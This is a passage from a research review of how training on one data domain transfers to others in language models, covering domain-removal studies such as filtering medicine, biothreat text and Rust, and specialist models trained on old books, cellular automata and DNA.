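| Head-and-neck CT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Head-and-neck PET | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Lee and colleagues call abdominal CT a hub because it helps many other domains, and PET an island because little transfers to it. The figures clearly support the description of PET, but abdominal CT is only slightly more useful than most other sources. Lee and colleagues also describe transfer as strongly asymmetric, but in this breakdown transfer between two domains never differs by more than 0.14 depending on direction.

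The weights were still useful for choosing a mixture. The mixture predicted to be best gave 56 percent of the budget to PET, 24 percent to abdominal CT and the minimum of 5 percent to each of the others. With 50,000 scans, its average loss was 0.0451, while a mixture in proportion to the available data had a loss of 0.0712, which is 58 percent higher. At 200,000 scans the difference was only 4 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model was by then close to its minimum loss or to the limit of its capacity.

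The law adds up the contributions from different sources and does not allow negative weights, so it cannot describe interference. Interference may have occurred in the classification of brain PET scans, where a model pretrained on the data-proportional mixture was 69.7 percent accurate after fine-tuning, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch and 78.1 percent for one pretrained on the optimized mixture. Lee and colleagues kept the weights constant for budgets from 10,000 to 200,000 scans and left larger models to future work, so their results don't show whether the weights change with model size.

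### When modalities stop competing

A modality is a form of data, such as text, speech or images. In more than 250 runs covering seven modalities, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, asked when training on two of them together beats training a separate model on each. Their largest model had 30 billion parameters. For modalities $i$ and $j$ in equal parts, they fitted

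$$L(N, D_i, D_j) = \frac{L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i + D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

The first term is the average loss of two separate models. The constant $C_{ij}$ is the most that joint training can lower the loss, and the last two terms represent competition between the modalities. With a small model or little data, competition outweighs the benefit and the joint model does worse than the separate models. As the model and dataset grow, the competition terms shrink until their sum equals $C_{ij}$. Beyond this "competition barrier", the joint model does better.

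For speech and text, the scaling law, fitted to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, predicted that a joint model would need the least compute to overtake separate models at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a joint model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate speech and text models, as predicted. It was more than four times the size of any model in the fit, but they tested only this one pair.

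In this law, the net benefit of joint training grows with model size because interference shrinks, while the underlying benefit $C_{ij}$ stays the same. The growth must therefore level off, whereas a power law for transfer has no ceiling. Under this formula, any pair with a positive $C_{ij}$ eventually crosses the barrier, so a predicted crossing far beyond the tested sizes depends heavily on the choice of formula.

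The training curves suggest how modalities compete. In one run of a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps while training on both modalities continued. Such pauses were rarer in larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute this to larger models having enough capacity to improve on both modalities at once.

The benefit may also depend on whether the training examples pair the two modalities. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, varied the number of paired examples, such as an image of one digit with a recording of another, while holding the total amount of data fixed. One task was to give the last digit of the sum of the two, which requires both the image and the recording. The models learned nothing about the sum until they had about 2,900 different pairs, and unpaired data never helped with it. Unpaired data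 did help on the parts of the task that required only one modality.

The speech and text in the 30-billion-parameter experiment came from separate collections, so the gain probably came from structure that speech and text share, not from examples linking the two. Ma and Narayanan kept model size fixed in their main experiments, and most of their models were small, so it is an open question whether larger models need fewer paired examples.

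## Experiments that remove one domain from the training data

A jointly trained model has always seen some of the target domain, so researchers test how much it can learn about that domain from other data by removing the domain from the training data, training on what remains, and comparing the result with a model trained on the full data. This measures spillover directly and can also expose hidden overlap.

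Removing one domain still leaves training data much broader than a specialist model's. If a model trained on everything except medicine learns little medicine, a model trained only on chess games would presumably learn even less. Strong spillover is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show that any single subject in the broad mixture would have been enough to produce it.

### Removing medicine from educational web text

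Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, since their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They counted clinical information, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology as medical, but not psychology, public health, childcare or non-medical biochemistry. Their training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and they tried three ways of filtering it:

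- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking keeps the whole page but gives the model no training signal for predicting the medical tokens. The model still reads them as context for the words that follow.
- Token removal masks the loss in the same way and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it either.

For a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$, the compute slowdown is

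$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

Here $C_b$ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model's loss on medical articles. Rathi and Radford read $C_b$ off a log-log plot of loss against compute, with straight lines between the points.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Compute in these runs grows with the square of model size, because the amount of training text grows in proportion to size. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the model trained with document filtering did about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but both slowdowns rose with size, so training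 on other subjects replaced less and less of what direct training on medicine would have provided.

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. Their written answers were often badly wrong. For example, one model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

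The exam scores are weaker evidence against spillover than they appear. Rathi and Radford tried the exams on smaller unfiltered models, but those models were too weak to give a useful signal. A filtered model could therefore have learned as much medicine as a small unfiltered one and still have scored near chance. They otherwise tested only the largest models on the exams, so the evidence that the slowdown grows with size comes entirely from loss.

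### How reliable the 7,000-fold figure is

The unfiltered models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is a range of about 900-fold in compute. A slowdown of 7,000 at the top of that range corresponds to a model trained with about an eighth of the smallest one's compute. The appendix describes the calculation as interpolation, but by this arithmetic the figure requires extrapolation. (The appendix also lists the settings for a model with 13 million parameters, which would extend the range far enough, but the paper does not say that it belonged to the unfiltered series.)

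Extending a straight line like this probably exaggerates the slowdown. If part of the loss is irreducible, as in the Chinchilla formula, the true curve is steeper at small amounts of compute, so the matching unfiltered model would need more compute than the straight line gives. The 30-fold figure for document filtering doesn't have this problem because it is well within the measured range.

Loss masking also affects the measurement directly. Training raises the probability of each correct next token and lowers the probability of all the others. A medical term that never counts as a correct answer can only lose probability, so the model will do badly at predicting medical text even if it has learned something about the subject. Token removal has the same effect. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that these methods look better when measured by loss, which is why they added the exams.

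Leftover medical text biases the results the other way, making spillover look stronger and the slowdown smaller. It affects document filtering most. By the token classifier's count, 37 percent of pages were more than one-tenth medical, but the document classifier flagged only 18 percent of pages. At least 19 percent of all pages were therefore more than one-tenth medical and stayed in the training data. The token methods leave less medical text behind, though their classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens.

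The true slowdown for medicine with no leftovers is thus unlikely to be as low as 30, but it could be well below 7,000.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

Two other studies filtered out subjects that developers want to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list drawn from papers relevant to biological threats, or 8.4 percent of the main training documents. The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of that subject, and the paper reports no decline in unrelated abilities.

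The filter was deliberately broad, so it removed even harmless biology that a model might have used to work out some of the answers. The test also had limited room to show a difference, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it got half the questions right, and guessing would get a quarter right. They used one model size, so the study can't show a trend with size. It does help separate facts from skills, because the filtered models lacked the facts but could understand and apply them when the prompt supplied the missing information.

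Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33 percent. The remaining ability could come from related science or from text that the filter missed.

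### Removing a skill instead of a body of facts

Medicine depends heavily on facts, such as the usual dose of a drug, that a model can't work out from other subjects like history or physics. A model might still learn a skill without training on its domain if the remaining data includes tasks that use parts of that skill.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters only on chess games in which no check occurs, then tested them on positions with a check. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and they must respond to the threat. The training games contained no replies to check, but they all obeyed the related rule that a player may not expose their own king to attack.

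One test compared the same two moves on pairs of boards, with one move legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. A model that always preferred the same move would therefore be right on only one board. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65 percent of pairs at the smallest size and 78 percent at the largest, while models trained on all games scored 93 to 97 percent. The gap narrowed from 29 percentage points to 19, the opposite of the pattern for medicine, although there was only one run at each size.

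By contrast, the total probability that the models gave to legal moves rose from 45 to 52 percent without checks in the training data and from 85 to 90 percent with them, so the gap stayed at about 39 points.

A separate experiment by Marosi and Antal supports the concern about loss masking. They kept the checks in the games but masked the loss on the replies. A model with 64 million parameters then put 48 percent of its probability on moves that would have been legal had the king not been in check. But among the legal replies, the one it gave the highest probability was the move actually played in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for a model trained without masking. The model looked much less capable when judged by the total probability it gave to legal replies than by how it ranked them.

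Chess also helps to explain why document filtering and token removal gave such different results for medicine. Researchers can identify every check exactly, so they can make both methods leave the same number of examples. When they did, removing whole games delayed the skill 78 to 87 percent as much as masking the replies. (They measured the delay by how much better the model had to become at the rest of chess before it reached a given level of the skill, so these figures are not directly comparable with compute slowdown.) The choice of method mattered little once both left the same number of examples, which suggests that leftover medical text accounts for much of the difference between slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 times.

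### Why the gap can widen as models improve

Marosi and Antal also measured how much the rest of the training data contributes to a skill, relative to the skill's own examples. They call this corpus support, $\tau$. For a single position it satisfies

$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau} = \frac{\text{odds of a legal reply, trained without the skill's examples}}{\text{odds of a legal reply, trained with all of them}}$$

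Both models must have the same loss on the rest of the data, so that neither is better at chess in general. A support of 0.15 means that the model learns 15 percent as much about replying to check from the other positions as it does from the replies themselves.

As the models improved, support fell from about 0.15 to 0.014, even though the model trained without the examples also improved. Over all positions combined, its odds of a legal reply grew 1.5-fold, while the fully trained model's grew fivefold. (Combining positions compresses these changes, so they imply a smaller fall in support than $\tau$ does.) The value of the skill's own examples grew faster than that of the rest of the data. Similarly, transfer from English supplied a shrinking share of the Python data that larger models could use.

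In chess, support showed no trend with model size among models with equal loss on the rest of the data, so the fall in support came from general progress and not from size itself. Rathi and Radford's larger models also trained on more text and progressed further, and Marosi and Antal argue that this explains why the medical slowdown rose with model size.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured corpus support for medicine. The relation had the same direction in all the skills Marosi and Antal tested, including the board game Othello, chemical formulas and English grammar. But when they used it, with no adjustable constants, to predict how much a partial filter would hurt a skill, the predictions worked well for chess and the capitals of countries and were far off for several other skills.

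### Astronomy, programming and mathematics

Marosi and Antal also removed whole subjects (astronomy, Chinese or the programming language Rust) from web text, and tested how often models predicted the next token correctly when this required knowledge of the removed subject. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed either standalone code or mathematics and replaced it with more of the other data to keep the total amount of training the same. They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and mathematics with GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). The table gives the percentage correct for models trained without and with the removed domain, and the last column gives the first score as a share of the second.

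| Domain removed (test) | Model sizes | Smaller model, without / with | Larger model, without / with | Gap in points | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 20M, 300M | 21.7 / 32.4 | 33.4 / 45.9 | 10.7 → 12.5 | 67% → 73% |
| Rust | 20M, 300M | 38.8 / 58.9 | 45.3 / 69.9 | 20.1 → 24.6 | 66% → 65% |
| Chinese | 20M, 300M | 26.7 / 33.0 | 34.1 / 42.7 | 6.3 → 8.6 | 81% → 80% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 1B, 5B | 2.4 / 24.4 | 25.0 / 48.8 | 22.0 → 23.8 | 10% → 51% |
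| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 1B, 5B | 11.0 / 27.0 | 44.3 / 64.6 | 16.0 → 20.3 | 41% → 69% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 1B, 5B | 3.0 / 22.8 | 11.6 / 38.0 | 19.8 → 26.4 | 13% → 31% |

In every row, the larger model scored higher without the domain than the smaller one did, but it also fell more points short of its full score. The share of the full score it kept was higher in four rows and about one percentage point lower in the other two.

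Larger model size made up for missing training data much better in some domains than in others. The 5-billion-parameter model trained without standalone code matched the 1-billion-parameter model trained with it. The larger model trained without mathematics did much better than the smaller one trained with it on school word problems, but much worse on competition problems.

These results probably overstate spillover. Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept data that mix code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, some of it about mathematics, and a model could learn a fair amount of programming from that data. They also tested only two sizes of this type of model, and the smaller one scored close to zero on HumanEval when trained without code, so its 10 percent share is unreliable.

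Rust doesn't fit a simple division between facts and skills. Programming is a skill, and other languages remained in the data, but the 300-million-parameter model trained without Rust still did worse on it than the 20-million-parameter model trained with it. Even a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 3 percent of the Rust documents left in predicted only 52 percent of Rust tokens, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model of the same size. The Rust functions it wrote compiled 18 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the unfiltered model.

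Whether a model can learn material removed from its training data seems to depend on whether the remaining data imply it. Much of what distinguishes Rust code is convention, such as keywords and the names of library functions, and a model can't deduce these from Python, just as it can't deduce a drug dose from physics. The legal replies to a check in chess, by contrast, follow from rules that apply in every game. Many subjects contain both kinds of knowledge, so a model trained without chemistry might learn to balance equations but not learn the melting points of compounds.

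### Which of the remaining data help

Researchers can trace the source of spillover by removing more data. In chess models with 9.7 million parameters, Marosi and Antal also stopped training on positions where the player was not in check but a move would expose their own king. This reduced corpus support for replies to check by 63 percent. Removing random groups of positions reduced it roughly in proportion to their size, by 33 percent when they made up 29 percent of the data and by 19 percent when they made up 16 percent. Closely related positions therefore provided an unusually large part of the support, though not all of it.

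Removing a domain also shows what it contributed to the others, but the result depends on what replaces it. When Zhao and colleagues removed standalone code and replaced it partly with more mathematics, average mathematics scores rose slightly at both 1 billion and 5 billion parameters. They attribute the rise to competition between the domains, but because the models also trained on more mathematics, it doesn't show that code itself interferes with learning mathematics.

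*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one dataset at a time when training models with fewer than a billion parameters, and measured the change in loss on code, mathematics and general knowledge. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, it found that code helped with mathematics, and more than mathematical web pages helped with code. Removing FineWeb-Edu, the same educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, raised the loss most in all three areas. The paper suggests that FineWeb-Edu's broad range of subjects connects the other domains, although some of the benefit may come from web pages that discuss code and mathematics directly. A specialist model trained on protein sequences or chess games would not have this kind of broad text in its training data.

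## Models trained on one kind of data alone

A model trained on a single source is a true specialist, so anything it can do in another domain is spillover. The main open question is whether training such a model at the scale of today's leading systems would produce general reasoning, meaning the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it outside the model's own subject. Direct evidence is limited and comes from models trained on old books, patterns generated by simple programs, or DNA.

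### Old books and a new programming language

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of compute. Python dates from 1991, so correctly dated text from before 1931 can't contain Python code.

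To test programming, they trained pairs of vintage and modern models with different amounts of compute and gave them the HumanEval problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct. This standard is lenient, since a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a problem 63 percent of the time.

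The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale and stayed far below their twins. Every program they got right was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit of an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understands inverse functions. But with 100 attempts, copying the encoder and changing a character at random might also produce the answer, and they don't report a comparison with that strategy. They also plot the results against compute, which combines model size with the amount of text.

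Some later history got through their filter. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues suggest this material may have come from misdated documents and from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Such material is unlikely to include much Python, but some of it may discuss computers.

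Poor transcription also hurt the vintage models' performance. In controlled runs, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts reached 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. But talkie did about as well as its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, so transcription errors are unlikely to be the main reason for its weakness in Python.

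Old books cover most of human life, including law, medicine, trade, mathematics and ciphers. The talkie experiment is therefore more like removing medicine from web text than training on protein sequences. It tests what a model can learn about one missing domain from broad text, and provides little evidence about models trained on narrow data.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several historical models on text from before and after each model's cut-off. It measures loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers.

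| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | Earlier text | Later text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |

The two largest models predict later text best, but the ratio does not appear to shrink with model size. They predict text from unfamiliar decades better mainly because they predict all text better. This is only a rough comparison because the models also differ in their training text and cut-off dates.

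A model trained only on old text can do worse than a general model on knowledge questions, even about its own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. talkie's base model came first in every category when models were scored on the probabilities they gave to candidate answers, partly because models trained on recent text favor modern-sounding answers. But in a second set of results, it scored 20.3 on knowledge questions, against 50.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

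A cut-off date harms a model less when the remaining text is modern. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, with monthly cut-offs between 2013 and 2024. These models performed nearly as well as models of similar size without a cut-off on tests of common sense and language, although they still did worse on several tasks.

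Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level successor in the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, their announcement still described that model as a plan. A larger vintage model could show whether the progress in Python goes beyond small edits.

### Patterns generated by simple rules

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Some produce uniform or repeating patterns, others apparent noise, and a few intricate structures.

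Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of GPT-2 on different rules. They then froze the middle layers and trained new input and output layers on two kinds of puzzle about changing shapes, and on chess games between strong players. Models trained on complex patterns generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better than those trained on uniform or repeating patterns. Some chaotic rules also gave poor results, perhaps because their output was too close to noise.

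Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity", but their experiments support a weaker claim. Most models eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly, so the benefit of training on automata was faster learning. The new layers also had to learn chess from human games. The study compared automaton rules but not model sizes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest larger models as future work.

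More recent studies briefly train models on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, a stage often called pre-pretraining. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used exercises such as sorting a sequence, removing duplicates, merging two sequences and matching brackets. They then reset the model's token embeddings to random values, because the symbols in these exercises don't correspond to words. They kept the other parameters and trained the whole model on text, code or mathematics.

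A 124-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 million tokens of exercises needed 45 percent less web text to reach the same loss. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 82 million tokens of exercises, the reduction was 34 percent. For code, the reduction fell from 33 percent in the smaller model to 25 percent in the larger one. But the larger models trained on about ten times as much data, so the number of tokens saved rose from about 0.3 billion to 2.1 billion for web text and 2.5 billion for code. As in the text-to-Python experiment, transfer grew in absolute terms but shrank as a share of the data, although the larger models also had 39 times as many exercise tokens.

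*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a richer kind of automaton. Each cell in a 12-by-12 grid had ten possible states, and a small neural network with random parameters set the update rule. Every training sequence had a different rule, so the language model had to infer the rule from the preceding grids rather than memorize it. Training first on 164 million tokens of this data lowered later perplexity on text, mathematics and code in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters.

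The table shows how much each kind of warm-up reduced perplexity compared with a model trained without it. The figures for merging sequences come from the perplexities Jiang and colleagues report at two larger sizes.

| Warm-up data | Later training data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging sequences | Web text (C4) | 3.2% (350 million) | 5.2% (1.3 billion) |
| Merging sequences | Code (CodeParrot) | 7.0% (350 million) | 2.6% (1.3 billion) |
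| Neural automata | Web text (OpenWebText) | 8.6% (400 million) | 5.8% (3 billion) |
| Neural automata | Educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 4% (1.6 billion) | 6% (3 billion) |

The benefit grew with model size in two rows and shrank in the other two. Each row compares only two sizes, and the larger models generally trained on more data, so there is no clear trend to fit a scaling law to.

The effect on reasoning also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 1.6-billion-parameter models for each test. Training on the automata raised the score on GSM8K from 36.6 to 37.9 percent with 32 attempts per problem, and on a set of varied reasoning tasks from 25.9 to 36.5 percent with four attempts.

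Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, warmed up a 254-million-parameter model on formal logic, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The warm-up lowered the final perplexity by only 1 percent but raised the average score on 17 small language tasks from 77.3 to 87.4 percent. Part of this gain may come from how they chose the tasks. They kept only those on which at least one model with an artificial warm-up reached 80 percent, which excludes any task that only the model without a warm-up learned well. The choice of artificial data also matters, since a warm-up on sorting and merging gave 76.8 percent, slightly below the score with no warm-up.

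*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether such gains are only a head start that disappears with enough ordinary training. It used models of 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of later training, and concluded that the benefit lasts.

It is unclear whether training on artificial data first justifies the compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compared artificial data with extra natural language at three compute budgets, assuming that natural text is plentiful. Artificial data did not outperform natural language at any budget, and no artificial source had a significantly better scaling exponent. But Lee and colleagues found that 164 million automaton tokens were a better warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. The largest budget in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* was $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about 1/200 of the compute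 in Lee and colleagues' largest run, so artificial data could still have a benefit that appears only at larger scale.

All these studies first train a model on artificial patterns, then measure how well it learns text, code or mathematics. Before the second stage, the models can't process language at all. The results show that artificial patterns provide a useful starting point for learning language, but they don't show that the models acquire general reasoning.

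### Training with no natural data

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also found that pre-training on structured random data reduced the amount of real data a model needed later. The paper argues that one such pre-training run could help with many different tasks, but acknowledges that calling the method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) omits the later training on natural data. Its models train only on the output of computer programs, and the system learns which programs are worth training on. Their predictions of text, images and music still improved as a power law in compute. Progress was much slower when the system drew programs from a fixed distribution instead. This is the clearest evidence here that zero-shot transfer from non-human data can grow predictably with scale, although "scale" again means compute,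 not model size alone.

A model trained on many programs could improve on English or music without knowing anything about either, by becoming very good at detecting patterns within a sequence. This would lower its loss on almost any structured data. Ordinary compression software can similarly shrink a text file without having learned from other texts, because it detects repetition as it reads. Detecting patterns is a general ability, but a falling loss doesn't show that the model can also plan, follow an argument or solve a multi-step problem.

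### Genome models that learn from examples

The Evo2 models were trained on a large amount of DNA, a natural source of data with little connection to human language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Each of their 100 rules transformed a string of eight bits, for instance by reversing it, flipping every bit or shifting the bits to the right. They used two of DNA's four letters to stand for 0 and 1 and a third to separate the examples, so the models could take the test without further training.

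All three sizes of Evo2, with 1 billion, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, became more accurate as the prompt included more examples. With 128 examples, the two larger models got more than 40 percent of the answers right. They did better than a strategy of always giving the most common output in the prompt, so they must have been using the input. Evo2 was not trained to solve puzzles about bits, so this ability is spillover from its specialized training.

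The level of ability is still low. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so 128 examples reveal half of everything a rule does, and Evo2 still got most of the remaining cases wrong. With a single example, it did much worse than the simple strategy. It did best at copying and at local changes, which may suit DNA, where sequences often repeat. It was weaker at shifting bits, and Breslow and colleagues suggest that this is because a shift of one letter can destroy a gene and is therefore rare in the training data. On one rule that ends with a shift, Evo2 scored 50 percent and Qwen3, a general language model, scored 100 percent. (Such scores for individual rules come from only eight trials each.)

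Evo2 did better overall than Qwen3 models of similar size, but this doesn't show that DNA teaches reasoning better than text does. Qwen3 received the bits as random digits with no arrows or line breaks, a format very different from its usual input. When Breslow and colleagues used ordinary 0s and 1s, Qwen3's scores rose sharply, though they attribute this to such tasks being in its training data.

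Accuracy rose sharply between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but barely changed between 7 billion and 40 billion. Training data increased too, from 1 trillion tokens to 2.4 trillion and then 9.3 trillion, so the largest model used about 22 times as much training compute as the middle one. The two larger models also had much longer training sequences than the smallest, which may account for part of the first jump. However, the number of examples needed to beat the simple strategy by a statistically significant margin kept falling with size, from 64 to 32 to 16.

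The largest Evo2 run used $2.25 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Among the specialist models in these studies, it is the closest to frontier scale. As far as this test can measure, its ability outside biology is limited to learning some simple rules from many examples.

### Code on its own

The studies of code-only models cited here measure performance only on code. The scaling law of Luo and colleagues, which covers models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, therefore can't show whether such models reason about other subjects, or whether the larger ones do so better. Code might still be a more promising source of general reasoning than DNA, because programs spell out procedures step by step.

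Researchers could test whether a model trained only on code has learned to reason without training it further on language, because source files contain English comments and a question could be written as a comment. A good answer would be hard to interpret, though, because the model might have learned to reason from the programs or from the English around them. Researchers could remove that English by deleting comments and replacing meaningful names with random symbols, but they would then need to give the model some language training or write the test entirely in code.

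### Would more scale make a specialist general?

The argument for generality is that rich data come from many different processes, too many for a model to memorize. Once the data are varied enough, the most efficient way to predict them may be a general mechanism that works out the current pattern from context and continues it. If so, the subject of the data matters less than their variety, and a large enough model trained on one kind of data would learn much the same mechanism as a language model.

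Evo2 learned rules from examples even though its training data contained no human language, and self-play on programs improved predictions of three unrelated kinds of data. Jiang and colleagues also found that shuffling the symbols in their exercises removed nearly all the benefit, so the structure was essential. In one test, a tiny model that had trained on nested brackets retrieved a value from a long list with 98 percent accuracy after further training, compared with 11 percent for a model without the bracket training. The skills that transferred in these cases were copying, looking things up and tracking position. Reasoning probably needs all three, but it isn't clear that they are sufficient.

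A specialist, like the models trained without medicine or Rust, can't learn facts that its data neither contain nor imply. This rules out general knowledge but not general reasoning, because a user can put the missing facts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. A user can easily do this with talkie, but a genome model can't read such a prompt, so in practice it would need to learn language first.

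A more serious objection is that models trained on narrow data may learn shortcuts that work only on that data. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this with simple automata. Models trained on them made little use of earlier states and did worse on the later tasks. Models trained on complex automata did use earlier states, even though the rule needs only the current one. Richer data seem to discourage the simplest shortcuts, but they don't guarantee abilities that transfer to other tasks.

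Training longer on a narrow source can reduce transfer. Jiang and colleagues found that, in two of three exercises, models with an intermediate loss on the exercise transferred best to web text, and models that had mastered it transferred less well. In the third, sorting, transfer kept improving as the loss fell. Lee and colleagues found that, for automata with ten or fifteen states per cell, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of data, although with two states it kept growing. It would therefore have been wrong in several of these cases to predict that a specialist model would become more general as it got better at its own subject.

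Some of what a specialist learns can also get in the way. Jiang and colleagues' small models scored 19 percent on the lookup task after training on an exercise that only involved copying. When the researchers kept only the attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and reset the rest, the score rose to 99 percent. The attention layers contained a useful general mechanism, but other parts of the network, adapted to the copying exercise, interfered with its use. Testing an unmodified specialist to show that it is narrow could therefore miss an ability that a little further training would reveal.

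These results make it likely that a large specialist model trained on varied data will learn to detect patterns outside its subject, but they give little reason to expect general reasoning from scale alone. In the most relevant comparison, between Evo2's two larger models, 22 times the compute produced almost no gain in accuracy, though this is only one comparison on one set of puzzles.

### Is there enough data in one domain?

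A developer would also need enough data to train a frontier-size specialist. The 90-billion-parameter model that the draft treaty's limit allows would need about 1.8 trillion tokens, at the usual twenty per parameter. Breslow and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, which serves as a second, higher target. The table shows how many times a model would have to go through each source to reach each target. The source sizes are the amounts particular projects used, so they are lower bounds on what exists.

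| Source | Tokens used | Passes for 1.8 trillion | Passes for 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes (Evo2) | 9.3 trillion | 0.2 | 4 |
| Code (the largest run by Yang and colleagues) | 1 trillion | 2 | 36 |
| Mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath, as used by Lee and colleagues) | 4 billion | 450 | 9,000 |

A model can usually train on the same data about four times before further repetition helps much less, so genomes could supply just about enough data for the larger run if most of Evo2's tokens were distinct. But a DNA token is a single letter carrying at most two bits of information, and Barnett's results for the cat genome suggest that little of this is predictable. A model may therefore learn much less from nine trillion letters of DNA than from nine trillion tokens of text.

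Code could supply the smaller run, though less easily than the table implies. Luo and colleagues got better results with 150 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, $10^{24}$ operations would train a model of 33 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which would take five passes through a trillion tokens of code. The trillion tokens in the run by Yang and colleagues also included many versions of the same programs in different languages, so they were less varied than a trillion tokens of distinct programs would be.

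On these figures, there is far too little mathematical data for either run. Other collections are surely larger than the 4 billion tokens in the table, but one would have to be more than a hundred times that size to allow even the smaller run with four passes. A developer could make up the difference by generating problems and solutions by computer. The quantity of artificial data has no upper limit, but its usefulness is constrained by variety, as the plateaus found by Lee and colleagues indicate.

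### An experiment that could settle it

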